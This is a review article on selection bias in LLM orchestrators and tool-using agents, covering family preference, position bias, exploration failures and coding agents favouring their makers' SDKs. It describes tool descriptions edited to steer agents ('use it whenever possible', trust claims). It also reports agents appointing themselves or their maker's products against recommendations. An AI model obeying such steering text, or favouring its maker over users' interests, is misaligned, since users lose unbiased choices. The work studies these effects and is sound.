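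DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also calling a stronger model from its own family, but GPT-5.5 was calling a weaker one, since Gao and colleagues place GPT-5.5 in their top tier and GPT-5.4 in the tier below. Price may have influenced the choice, because the prompt told orchestrators that cost matters. Judging by total spending and tokens used, GPT-5.4 cost roughly $1.40 per million tokens, against $4.40 for GPT-5.5. But six other models in the pool were cheaper than GPT-5.4, so price alone doesn't explain the choice. GPT-5.5 remains the best candidate for family preference in this benchmark, though the evidence comes from only 19 calls.

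An orchestrator's choices are better compared with those of other companies' orchestrators than with chance, just as Awuni and colleagues compared several judges on the same answers. Gao and colleagues report that Anthropic's and Google's models received more than their share of calls from nearly all other companies' orchestrators. Gemini-3-Flash's ratio of 1.48 is therefore less remarkable, since outsiders favoured Google too. The Claude models' neutral result is also harder to interpret. If outsiders call Claude models more often than chance and Claude orchestrators don't, the Claude orchestrators may be calling the other Claude model less often than its reputation would lead them to. Gao and colleagues do not make this comparison, which would have to be done model by model because the only Claude model that Claude Opus 4.7 can call is Claude Sonnet 4.6, while outsiders can call either.

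*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that orchestrators in mixed pools gave helpers from their own family about 20 percentage points more of the work than an even share. Hiding the helpers' identities improved most safety measures for the one orchestrator tested this way, but the paper does not report whether it reduced the family's share. Like the chance level, an even share does not account for differences in skill.

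### How many delegations were there?

The delegation totals in DecisionBench are inconsistent. The analysis of whether orchestrators chose the best peer covers 1,171 delegations, but multiplying the average number of calls per task by the number of tasks gives about 3,300. The four orchestrators with stated totals in the table above made 1,267 calls, which is more than the 1,171 for all eleven orchestrators. Two of those four have the same total, 594, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

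Calls that could not be labelled by type of work may have dropped out of the analysis, which would reconcile most of this, although the paper describes the measure as covering every call. To say which peer was best for a call, Gao and colleagues first infer what kind of work the orchestrator was doing from the steps before the call. An orchestrator that delegates at once leaves no steps to infer this from. Their rules also give no label to a GAIA step in plain text with fewer than two tool calls before it. Most delegation took place on GAIA, yet 688 of the 832 calls in the four conditions with cards carry a label that belongs mainly to BFCL. So the missing two thirds are probably mostly GAIA calls.

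The ratios still hold if their totals come from the fuller count. The best-peer results are less reliable because they may cover only an unrepresentative third of the delegations.

### Choosing the best peer

The best-peer measure is the share of delegations in which the orchestrator called the peer with the highest pass rate on the skill the orchestrator had been using most. The pass rates come from a separate set of trial tasks that every model attempted before the main experiment. A program labelled each step with one of seven skills, such as numerical computation or retrieving information, and calculated how often each model passed tasks that involved each skill. For each later delegation, the program also identified the skill the orchestrator had been using most. With ten peers, random choice would pick the best peer about 10% of the time.

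Orchestrators that knew only names picked the best peer in 14.2% of their calls, not far above chance. That share rose to 20.8% with pass rates in the prompt and to 15.5% with the outside models' assessments, but fell to 7.5% with descriptions built from public claims. With cards available on demand, it was 29.5%, about double the share with names alone.

The share of calls that went to the best peer roughly doubled, from 14.2% to 29.5%, but the number of such calls fell from about 48 of 339 to about 36 of 122. Calls to other peers fell from 291 to 86. The orchestrators mostly gave up poor delegations and did the work themselves.

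Advice in the prompt, rather than the cards, may have made the orchestrators give up. Every prompt with cards also told the orchestrator to call a peer when the peer's pass rate was materially higher than its own, and not to call one when the gain was worth less than the cost. The baseline prompt lacked this advice. An orchestrator that followed it would delegate less and choose better, and no condition tested the advice and the cards separately.

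Comparing pass rates given in the prompt with the same pass rates available on demand is cleaner, because the advice and the cards are identical. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers should offer such information through a tool. They suggest that a model compares peers more carefully when it reads cards as it needs them, and is more likely to go by familiar names when the list is in the prompt. But the 20.8% rate comes from 250 calls and the 29.5% rate from 122, and with samples that small, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time even if the two methods worked equally well.

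Those 688 calls were labelled tool-call accuracy, the program's default for any tool call that involves neither retrieval nor numbers. So for 83% of the calls in the conditions with cards, the best peer was whichever model had done best on that one skill in the trials. An orchestrator that sent every call to that model would have scored about 83% without looking at the task, far more than any real orchestrator in the study. A high score therefore doesn't show whether an orchestrator chose carefully or just happened to use that model by default.

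The top-ranked peer may not be the best choice either, because the ranking ignores price and rests on a small number of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth of eleven after passing 41 of its 52 trial tasks on tool-call accuracy. That pass rate has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, so models a few places apart may be equally good.

### Better choices, the same scores

The next table compares the baseline with the condition with cards on demand. Scores are percentages averaged over the eleven orchestrators, and the last column gives the average number of delegations per task in each condition.

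| Benchmark | Names only | Cards on demand | Estimated ceiling | Delegations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7 | 40.8 | 67.5 | 0.41 → 0.19 |
| τ-bench | 69.5 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 0.02 → 0.00 |
| BFCL | 53.6 | 53.9 | 84.9 | 0.17 → 0.06 |

Across all the tasks, Gao and colleagues estimate that scores changed by only 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +1.7. The orchestrators saved a little money, spending an average of 19.9 cents instead of 21.1 on a GAIA task and 7.6 cents instead of 8.3 on a BFCL task. The average GAIA task also took 79 seconds instead of 105.

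A rough calculation shows why better choices had no detectable effect on the scores. The rates in the table imply about 380 delegations in the 4,675 runs with cards on demand. If the share of well-chosen delegations had risen from 14.2% to 29.5%, as the measure suggests, the best peer would have received 58 more calls. If each of those calls raised the chance of solving the task by 30 percentage points, which is a generous assumption, the orchestrators would have solved about 17 more tasks, or 0.4% of the total. The experiment could not have detected a gain that small, and the actual number of calls to the best peer fell.

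GPT-5.5 delegated too rarely for family preference to have lowered its average score much. It delegated 52 times in 2,125 runs, or about once every 40 tasks, whereas GPT-5 made more than eight model calls per task in Su and colleagues' experiment. If GPT-5.5 had chosen at random, it would have sent GPT-5.4 about 14 fewer calls. Even if all 14 had turned a success into a failure, GPT-5.5's average score would have dropped by less than a percentage point.

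The averages hide some large changes. Gemini-3-Flash rose from 40.6% to 57.1% on GAIA with cards on demand, and its best-peer share rose from 11% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse on GAIA in all four conditions with cards, by 4.5 to 6.8 points. Gao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these changes may be luck.

### What the ceiling assumes

The estimated ceiling is 15 to 31 points above the actual scores, depending on the benchmark. The best-peer measure covers only the calls that an orchestrator made, whereas the ceiling is based on the orchestrator handing over whole tasks, including the great majority that it kept for itself. Most of the gap between the scores and the ceiling comes from tasks that the orchestrators never delegated, so choosing better peers for a few calls may not narrow it.

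Gao and colleagues calculate the ceiling by taking each task from the baseline, identifying the main skill it requires, and supposing that the orchestrator had passed the whole task to the peer with the best trial record on that skill. They assume that the peer would succeed as often as it did in the trials, even without seeing the earlier conversation, and that planning the call and using the reply would add no overhead. MiniMax-M2.5, which solved 17% of the GAIA tasks, would solve 80% under these assumptions.

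The peer might not succeed as often as it did in the trials, because a trial record on one skill mixes tasks from different benchmarks. Information retrieval, for example, appears in both GAIA and τ-bench, and a peer that did well on τ-bench conversations may do worse on a GAIA question with the same label. The peer might also do worse because it sees only what the orchestrator writes, not the earlier conversation. When Gao and colleagues assumed that peers perform at only 70% of their trial level, the gap shrank to 15 points on GAIA, 6 on τ-bench and 19 on BFCL.

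In another respect, the ceiling is too low because it allows only one delegation per task, although an orchestrator could split a task and send each part to a different specialist. Even the crude rule of sending every GAIA task to Gemini-3.1-Pro might beat it. That model scored 93% on GAIA, at about six cents a task, well above the "ceiling" of 67.5%. If it did as well when called as a peer, an orchestrator following this rule would beat both the estimate and every other orchestrator in the pool. Calling the same model every time would then be sensible, and would count as default-model bias only if the orchestrator would do the same when the evidence favored another model.

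### A default between two nameless peers

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, tested how models respond to such evidence in a setting without companies or reputations. A model had to pass simple sums, such as 24 × 3, to one of two simulated peers, called only Peer A and Peer B. In the main version, A answered correctly with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. Before each choice, the prompt showed how often the model had called each peer and how often that peer had been right, with a reminder that a peer with few attempts may deserve another try. Each model did 30 runs of 50 choices.

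A good chooser would try both peers for a while and then mostly call A, the more reliable one. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 instead tended to make nearly all 50 calls to one peer, and in many runs that peer was B. They split their calls just as unevenly when the two peers were equally reliable. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two but still often settled on one peer early.

This could happen to a chooser that always follows the higher success rate. If it tries each peer once, there is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that A fails and B succeeds. B's success rate then always stays above zero, so the chooser never calls A again and A's rate stays at zero. Over the remaining 48 rounds, the chooser gets about five fewer correct answers than it would by calling A, the better peer. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that such a chooser's average loss grows in proportion to the number of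 rounds.

They compared the models with a standard exploration algorithm, the upper confidence bound or UCB, which avoids the trap by giving credit for uncertainty. It computes a score for each peer and calls the one with the higher score:

score = success rate so far + √(ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of rounds and *n* is how often the algorithm has called that peer. Suppose that after ten rounds A has been right in four of eight attempts and B has failed both of its two. A scores 0.50 + 0.54 = 1.04, and B scores 0 + 1.07 = 1.07. The algorithm tries B again because two attempts are too few to judge by. As *n* grows, the second term shrinks, and the better peer gets most of the calls.

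Some of the models' choices are less mistaken than they look, since sticking with one of two equally reliable peers does no harm, and 50 rounds are not many for telling 60% reliability from 50%. But Qwen2.5-7B often stayed with A even when A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to overreaction to early results. A peer that is right only 10% of the time would seldom look better early on by luck, so a habit of picking the first name on the list may be the better explanation. Swapping the order of the peers would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

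A further test measured whether Qwen2.5-7B could be helped to explore when its two peers had success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. With the ordinary prompt, it called the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds in 50% of runs, no better than choosing a peer by coin toss at the start and never switching. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt cut this to 23.3%. The figure fell to zero when a program calculated the scores and the model only had to read them, so the model could follow a good exploration policy but could not reliably do the arithmetic.

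### Defaults in larger groups

Choi and colleagues also let models choose partners for discussing questions. In one experiment, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each had a different passage, and only two of the passages helped to answer the question. Which copies had them changed at random from one question to the next, so no copy was consistently a better partner than the others. The copies still often settled on a single partner, although the prompt asked them to balance trying new partners against returning to good ones. They did worse than if they had picked partners at random. A preference for models from the same family can't explain this, since all ten were the same model.

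In another experiment, GPT-5 worked on hard science questions with three much weaker models and chose Qwen2.5-7B as its partner in 294 of 297 cases. Qwen2.5-7B was the best of the three, having answered 35% of the questions correctly before any discussion, against 28% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10% for Mistral-7B. But GPT-5 had hardly tested the other two, and Choi and colleagues present its choice as attachment to an apparently arbitrary early favourite. GPT-5 finished at 66% with its own choices and at 67% when an algorithm related to UCB chose its partners, a negligible difference on 99 questions. The choice of partner mattered more for weaker models. Qwen2.5-7B finished at 33% with its own choices and at 58% with the algorithm's.

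Early luck can create a default only if the orchestrator has a record of which calls succeeded. Choi and colleagues' models had a running score for every peer. An orchestrator that starts each task afresh has no such record, and within the task it may get no feedback on whether a reply was right. If luck alone explained the preference, the favoured models would also vary from task to task, and the differences would largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks. GPT-5 still chose OpenAI models 98% of the time in Su and colleagues' first pool, so its choices must have been biased by something already present when each task began, such as the instructions, the descriptions of the models or what GPT-5 had learned in training.

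## Choosing among interchangeable tools

Some tools are much closer substitutes for each other than the models in a pool are. A marketplace may offer five weather services that can all report the temperature in Paris. If a model calls the same one almost every time, the request doesn't account for the choice. In October 2025, Blankenstein and colleagues at Oxford and Microsoft published a benchmark built from such cases, which they revised in 2026.

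### Distance from an even split

The researchers started with the catalogue of RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services. A program grouped services with similar descriptions, GPT-4 removed those that couldn't do the same job, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. They kept ten groups of five tools, for tasks such as forecasting the weather, identifying a language and geocoding (converting between addresses and map coordinates). For each group, GPT-4 also wrote 100 requests that any of the five tools could answer.

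Each model received every request five times. The tools stayed in the same circular order, but the list began with a different tool each time, so each tool came first once. The model wrote brief reasoning and then made at most one call.

To measure bias, Blankenstein and colleagues use the total variation distance between a model's choices and an even split:

bias = ½ × Σ |share of tool *i* − 1/*K*|

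*K* is the number of tools in the group, so with five tools an even share is 20%. Suppose one tool gets 60% of the calls and the other four get 10% each. The first tool differs from an even share by 0.4 and each of the others by 0.1. These differences add up to 0.8, and half of that is 0.4, which means that 40% of the calls would have to go to a different tool to make the split even. The measure is 0 for an even split and 0.8 when one of the five tools gets every call. A chooser that picks uniformly at random would score about 0.04 over 500 calls.

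Applying the same formula to the share of calls that went to each position in the tool list gives a position bias. The combined score is the average of the two biases.

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
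| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

All seven models had bias scores far above what chance would produce. In the geocoding group, some tools received up to ten times as many calls as others. Within the Qwen3 series, larger models were less biased than smaller ones. Making a model's output more random reduced the bias only a little. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 2 lowered its combined bias score from 0.350 to 0.285.

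### A favourite tool or a favourite position

In most groups, a model had a strong tool bias or a strong position bias, but seldom both. This is partly because the list rotates, so each tool appears equally often in every position. A model that always calls the same tool therefore picks every position equally often, and scores 0.8 for tool bias and 0 for position bias. A model that always calls the first tool on the list calls all five tools equally often, and scores 0 for tool bias and 0.8 for position bias. A model that followed each habit on half the requests would score 0.4 on both. The combined score is 0.4 in all three cases, so GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek, at 0.377, score close to a model that chooses only by these habits.

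Blankenstein and colleagues also suggest a behavioural reason, that models fall back on position when no tool stands out. Experiments with newer models support this. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tools described in the format of the Model Context Protocol. When two tools for placing orders differed only in name, all five models took the first one in 92–100% of trials. In another test, two email tools differed only in that one could also send a copy to a second person. The models took the first tool in 81–100% of trials if the request didn't mention a copy. When it did, every model always picked the tool that could send one, even if that tool came second.

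*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern with pairs of tools. When the two listings were identical, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini picked the first about 86% of the time. The order made no difference to nano's choice when only one tool covered the region or language the user needed.

Being listed first can help or hurt a tool. In Wang's exploratory trials with two neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first tool only 21% of the time. Yet the same model always picked the first tool in Li and colleagues' order-placing test when only the names or the descriptions differed. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the task or the prompt, so shuffling the list for each request is safer than correcting for an assumed advantage of the first tool.

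Order also affects what agents choose from other lists. In *The Default Trap* (2026), reversing a list of accounts reduced the rate at which agents chose the default account by 63 to 98 percentage points. A model pool is also a list, so its order could affect call counts like those of Su and colleagues.

### What makes one tool the favourite

Shuffling evens out position bias but not tool bias. To look for causes of tool bias, Blankenstein and colleagues recorded seven features of each of the 50 tools, such as its age, description length, number of parameters and number of promotional words. The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the wording of the requests, but this was a weak predictor for some models. The correlation was 0.41 for Qwen, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini.

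Together, the seven features explained from 14% (GPT-4.1 mini) to 39% (ToolLLaMA) of the variation in shares. The lower figure is no more than chance would produce, because seven unrelated features would explain about 14% of the variation among 50 tools. A random forest, which is a more flexible statistical model, often predicted worse than guessing the average share.

The researchers changed the tools' metadata and measured what share of calls shifted between tools. With Gemini, replacing all the descriptions, including those of the parameters, with random text shifted 45% of calls. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description shifted 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted 34%. Changing names had smaller and less consistent effects. Results also varied between groups of tools. Swapping descriptions reversed the two tools' popularity in one group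 but had little effect in another.

Scrambling all of the tools' text made the choices less even, and Gemini's tool bias rose from about 0.37 to more than 0.42. The choices should have become more even if the text alone caused the bias, so some preference must come from whatever the researchers left in place, which included some of the parameter fields.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that these fields matter a great deal. They took metadata from 367,174 real tools and found that tools with the same name often ask for their inputs in different ways: 169 tools called `send_email` used 78 different sets of parameters. They then gave models sets of tools that differed in only one respect, and separated the effect of that difference from the effect of position with a standard model of choice:

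probability of choosing tool *i* = exp(β*x*ᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*x*ⱼ + γⱼ)

Here *x* is 1 if the tool has the version under test, usually the more common one, and 0 if it has the alternative. β is the strength of the preference for that version, and γ is the advantage the tool gets from its position. Among the statistically clear effects, the median β was 3.82 for parameters, which means the common version multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 46. For the name of the server that offers the tool, the median was 1.48, which multiplied the odds by about 4. More detailed descriptions also made a tool more likely to be selected, and the tool's own name rarely mattered.

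Blankenstein and colleagues found that parameters mattered least, but they scrambled the parameters' written explanations, whereas Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure.

Some of these preferences may be sensible guesses about what a tool can accept. When Li and colleagues renamed the recipient field of an email tool from `to` to `recipient_id`, the models chose that tool in only 1–10% of trials, compared with 35–51% when the field was renamed `receiver`. The name `recipient_id` suggests that the tool needs an ID number, which the user hadn't given. The difference disappeared when both tools had the same explanation of the field.

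### Training on one tool's documentation

A preference may also come from training, if a model has read much more about one tool than about its competitors. Blankenstein and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, which had called a language-identification service from API-Ninjas in only 0.6% of runs. They trained the model on about 3.5 million tokens of articles, guides and release notes, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, that repeatedly mentioned the service and its description.

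The service's share of calls had risen to 12.2% after a third of the training and was 12.8% by the end. Exposure raised the share about twentyfold, but it was still below the 20% that an even split would give. Most of the increase came early, so more of the same text might not have made the service a favourite.

The experiment covers only one model and one service. It compares the trained model with the same model before the extra training, rather than with a copy trained on neutral text, so some of the increase could come from the extra training itself. Still, the result suggests that coding agents could come to favour their makers' services if their training data contain a lot of the makers' documentation.

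Training could also explain why GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the largest Qwen3 model tended to favour the same tools in the benchmark, although different companies made them. Large collections of web text overlap, so these models may have been trained on much of the same material. Model families still differ in which of several equivalent tools they prefer, and *AgentProv* (2026) describes a method that uses these differences to audit companies that sell access to models. The differences appeared even when the order of the tools was randomised and their descriptions were equal in length.

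### Descriptions written to attract calls

The tools in the benchmark had ordinary descriptions, but a provider can write a description to attract models. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. They took 258 tasks that each needed one tool, added a copy of the tool with an edited description, and ran every pair in both orders.

Adding one sentence to a tool's description was enough to change most choices. The sentence called the tool the most effective one for the purpose and told models to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Combining several edits, including a claim of active maintenance and a usage example, raised the ratio of edited to original use to about 12 to 1. The effect on Qwen2.5-7B was almost as strong.

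Blankenstein and colleagues found little connection between promotional words and a tool's share of selections. The results are compatible, because a few words such as "efficient" or "robust" are much milder than an instruction to call the tool whenever possible.

Faghih and colleagues also tested company names. When they added that OpenAI had developed a tool, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used that copy 44% more than the original. The increase was almost the same with Google's name (43%) and Meta's (42%), so the model seems to have responded to well-known companies in general, not to its own maker. OpenAI's o4-mini reacted much more strongly to a claim that OpenAI trusted the tool, using the edited copy in 76.0% of cases and the original in 8.8%. Faghih and colleagues tried only OpenAI's name with this model, so another famous name might have worked just as well.

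Wang repeated the praise test with newer models and made sure the added phrases contained no checkable information. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. Adding a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised a tool's share no more than adding a single superlative.

Praise also led to mistakes, which a test with two equally good tools could not have detected. When one tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, nano chose that tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. In one example, the user had a 300 MB file, and one tool accepted files up to 5 MB while the other accepted up to 2 GB. With praise, nano picked the 5 MB tool in 80% of trials. Mini made fewer such errors, and neither model ever picked a tool that lacked the required region or language.

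A more informative description can also lead models to choose a tool more often. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, assembled ten groups of five real servers that offer similar tools through the Model Context Protocol. In each group they rewrote one server's description to make it accurate and complete, and GPT-4o-mini then chose that server 72% of the time. They compare this with an even share of 20%, but the server's share before the rewrite would be a better baseline, since models rarely split their calls evenly. Picking the only server that clearly describes what it does may also be a good choice.

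### Filtering, then choosing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues' remedy separates identifying the tools that can do a job from choosing one of them, two decisions that a model usually makes together. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the list of tools and names every tool that can do the job. A program then picks one of these at random, and the main model sees only that tool.

The researchers tested the filter on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, of which two to five were suitable. The filter found 88.6% of the suitable tools (its recall), and 99.6% of the tools it named were suitable (its precision). With GPT-4.1 mini as the main model, the remedy cut tool bias from 0.338 to 0.108 and position bias from 0.422 to 0.079. Some of the remaining bias arose because GPT-4.1 mini seemed to have trouble calling one of the weather services, even when it was the only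 tool available.

The filter's incomplete recall matters most when few tools are suitable. With two suitable tools, the filter named both in only 54% of cases. In most of the others it named just one, leaving no random choice to make. If it tends to omit the same tool, the filter reintroduces the bias. Its high precision may also drop when providers write misleading descriptions, because a small model can accept a highly praised tool whose limit is too low.

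Wang's results suggest that registries could make filtering easier by listing tools' limits in separate fields and leaving out the sales text. In trials with numerical limits, nano picked the capable tool 88% of the time from this format, up from 49% when it read prose with praise. It picked the capable tool 84% of the time from prose without praise, so most of the gain came from weakening the effect of praise. A warning in the prompt that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five models tested.

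### When an even split is the wrong goal

Blankenstein and colleagues matched their tools by function, but not by speed, price or accuracy. If tools with the same function differ in those respects, a user may be better off when the model chooses some of them more often than others.

In *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026) compared three web search services, Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo, on 200 questions. All three accept the same kind of query, but they differed in cost, speed, success rate and the quality of the answers a model could write from their results. On 85 of the questions, the two best services did equally well, so an even split between them would have done no harm. On 106, the best service led the second best by an average of 0.32 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Knowing in advance which service would do best on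 each question, and choosing accordingly, would have cut costs by 37.5% and raised quality by 11.8% compared with always using the best single service.

The differences were much larger in another of their tests, where three systems answered yes-or-no questions correctly 64.3%, 52.0% and 12.3% of the time. Splitting calls evenly among them would have given the right answer about 43% of the time, compared with 64% for always calling the best system. But about 30% of the best system's calls took longer than the 1.5 seconds allowed.

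Chu and colleagues built a router to balance the two. It estimates each service's quality for the request at hand and divides it by a cost in time:

score = quality / (1 + time / time allowed)

A service with a quality of 0.65 that takes all the time allowed scores 0.325, while an instant service with a quality of 0.1 scores 0.1. If the router added points for speed instead, the instant service could win despite its poor answers. To keep learning, the router adds a bonus for services whose quality is still uncertain, much like the UCB algorithm in Choi and colleagues' experiments. The router answered 60.1% of the yes-or-no questions correctly in about half the time the best system took. But in a small live test of 30 questions, Tavily was so much better than the other services that the router did no better than always calling Tavily.

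Providers have a different interest in how calls are split, because many charge for each request. If one of their tools receives ten times the calls of an equally good rival, it earns about ten times as much. Choosing randomly among capable tools protects providers from losing business because of a parameter name or a position in the list, but it also gives a slow or inaccurate service as many calls as a better one.

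To do better than random choice, a model needs to know how the tools have performed. Faghih and colleagues propose that agents share records of past use, through a trusted third party or a decentralised system, because a provider can write anything in a tool's description. Until such records exist, random choice also has the advantage of giving every capable tool enough calls to build a record.

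## Coding agents and their makers' products

The companies that make language models also sell access to them, so they benefit when other people's software uses their models. Coding agents now make many of the decisions about which model to use. A coding agent is a language model in a harness that lets it read and edit a developer's files and run commands. If a developer asks Anthropic's Claude Code to add automatic summaries to a website, Claude Code has to choose a model to write them, and the developer may go on paying for that model for years. A coding agent's options often include its own maker's products, whereas most of the weather and search services in the tests of interchangeable tools had no tie to the companies behind the models.

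### Claude Code and Codex in three roles

In May 2026, the newsletter Free Systems published *The Quiet Bundling*, which reports experiments that grew out of a class on AI. The class put its questions to a "council" of five models. The models answered, read each other's answers and revised their own, and then a "chairman" model combined everything into one reply. Claude Code wrote the council's program and always made Claude the chairman. To find out whether this was a pattern, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex.

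In one study of code review, Claude and Codex each graded 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality, which the researchers attributed at random to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent meaningfully favoured code labelled as its own. Claude gave about the same grades to code labelled as Claude's and as Codex's, and Codex graded code labelled as its own slightly higher than code labelled as Claude's. Both gave somewhat higher grades to code labelled as human-written.

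The agents behaved differently when they had to write code. Each received 25 Python files with a missing function that needed a language model, for instance to classify or summarise text. The files contained no AI software, so the agent had to choose a software development kit (SDK), the package through which a program calls a company's models. In the first condition, the agent could use any SDK. In the second, the prompt listed the Anthropic and OpenAI SDKs with identical descriptions. In the third, the prompt listed both but described the rival company's SDK as faster and better documented, with invented benchmark figures. Five repetitions gave 125 runs for each agent in each condition, or 750 in total.

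Given a free choice, Claude used Anthropic's SDK more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. The tasks were the same, so at least one of the agents was not choosing on merit. When told that the rival's SDK was better, Codex mostly switched to Anthropic's. Claude stayed with Anthropic's in 88% of runs, and the other runs were on tasks for which Anthropic had no equivalent product.

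In the largest study, which had 1,200 runs, the agents designed evaluations for 30 situations, such as certifying an election, settling a contract dispute or examining a patent. In half of the tasks, the agent had to appoint one model to a position of authority. In the rest, it had to assign an evaluator to each of four answers, which came from Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. The prompt had four versions. One left the choice open, one listed four candidate models, one added to that list that the agent's main rival had been the most reliable in a recent benchmark, and one recommended Gemini instead.

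Both agents almost always appointed their own model when they could name any model. Codex appointed itself less consistently when it saw a list of four models, from which random choice would have given each model 25% of the positions. Codex also generally followed a recommendation to use another model, but Claude still appointed itself in 92% of runs when the prompt recommended a competitor.

### The same model without its harness

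The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same tasks through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code's instructions and tools. The model chose Anthropic's SDK in only 22% of runs and OpenAI's in most of the others. When the prompt described OpenAI's SDK as better, the model chose Anthropic's in 16% of runs, compared with 88% inside Claude Code. In the evaluation study, when the prompt recommended a competitor, the model chose itself in 7% of runs, compared with 92% inside Claude Code.

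The model was the same in both settings, so something in the harness must have caused these differences. For SDKs, the harness reversed the model's preference. The bare model already leaned towards OpenAI, which is why the invented benchmark figures favouring OpenAI moved its choice by only six points.

The result for self-appointment is harder to interpret, because *The Quiet Bundling* reports a bare-interface figure only for prompts that recommended a competitor. The bare model may also appoint itself when given a free choice, but accept a recommendation more readily than Claude Code does. The paper also reports no bare-interface test of GPT-5.3, so Codex's preference for OpenAI could come from the model, the harness or both.

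The researchers attribute Claude's SDK choices to a "skill" in the harness, which is a package of instructions and reference material. The model sees a short description of each skill and opens the rest when the description fits the task. Claude Code's `claude-api` skill covers Anthropic's interface. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the benchmarks seemed designed to push it towards OpenAI, that it was Claude, and that the description of `claude-api` mentioned building with Anthropic's SDK. It then chose Anthropic. The description only stated when to open the skill, but Claude apparently took it as a reason to prefer Anthropic.

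This reasoning is direct evidence that the description was a factor in at least one choice of SDK. But Claude also mentions its own identity in the reasoning, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what actually determined its choice. There is no such evidence for self-appointment, since Claude did not mention the skill when it appointed itself. The researchers infer that the harness gives the model a general sense that it is Claude and should prefer Claude.

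Other experiments make both explanations plausible. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models' preferences followed the identity an experimenter gave the models, even when that identity was false. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) revisited an experiment in which a mild sponsorship cue in the system prompt led most leading models to recommend a flight at about twice the price.

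According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's bundled skills are available in every session unless the user turns them off with a setting. Researchers could therefore easily test the skill's effect directly by repeating the SDK tasks with bundled skills turned off and the rest of the harness unchanged. If Claude still chose Anthropic in nearly nine runs out of ten, the skill would be a poor explanation for that choice.

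### What the skill contains

Anthropic's public documentation, *Claude API skill*, describes the skill as a reference with code examples, current model names, prices and common mistakes. According to the documentation, the skill activates when a project already imports an Anthropic SDK or the user asks for help with Claude, but not for general programming or for code that imports another company's AI software. By this description, the skill should not have activated during most of the SDK tasks, because the files imported no AI software.

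In the version Anthropic was publishing in September 2026, the skill's own activation rule also covers tasks that need a language model when nobody has named a provider, including summarising, classifying and rewriting text. A developer who asks for automatic summaries without naming a company would therefore get Anthropic's documentation and, most likely, its SDK. The rule excludes requests that name another provider and projects that already use one. If Claude finds signs of another provider after opening the skill, it is supposed to stop and ask whether the user wants to switch.

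The 88% figure comes from prompts that named OpenAI's SDK. Under these exceptions in the September rule, Claude might not have opened the skill in those runs. But the experiments took place months earlier, soon after Anthropic introduced the skill in March 2026, when the rule may have been different. The published percentages may therefore not describe the current Claude Code. The researchers say they replicated their results with newer models, but give no figures.

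The September file also contains an instruction to use Claude Opus 5 unless the user asks for another model. An orchestrator that followed it would show something very like default-model bias. For example, it might build an email-sorting program that runs on Opus 5, although a smaller Claude model could do the job for less money. The cause would be a written instruction that anyone can read and the company can change in a day.

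### Comparing models with unaffiliated ones

Zhang and colleagues studied provider preferences in code in 2025, before agents like these were common. They gave seven models 17,014 programming prompts and measured how unevenly the resulting code used different providers. The median Gini index was 0.80, where 0 means an even spread and values near 1 mean that one provider gets almost everything.

A model that uses one company's services heavily isn't necessarily favouring its own maker. DeepSeek's model, for example, used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs. Zhang and colleagues found a hint of maker preference in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which used Google's services most in 8 of the 15 situations where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered one. Most of the other models preferred Amazon. But Meta's Llama also leaned towards Google over Amazon, so some models may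 favour Google's services for reasons unrelated to who made the model.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, dealt with this problem by adding a control group. They posted their study in May 2026 and revised it in December. They define "vertical integration bias" as the tendency of a model to use its maker's services more than unaffiliated models do on the same tasks:

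bias = share of the model's code that uses its maker's services − average share for the controls

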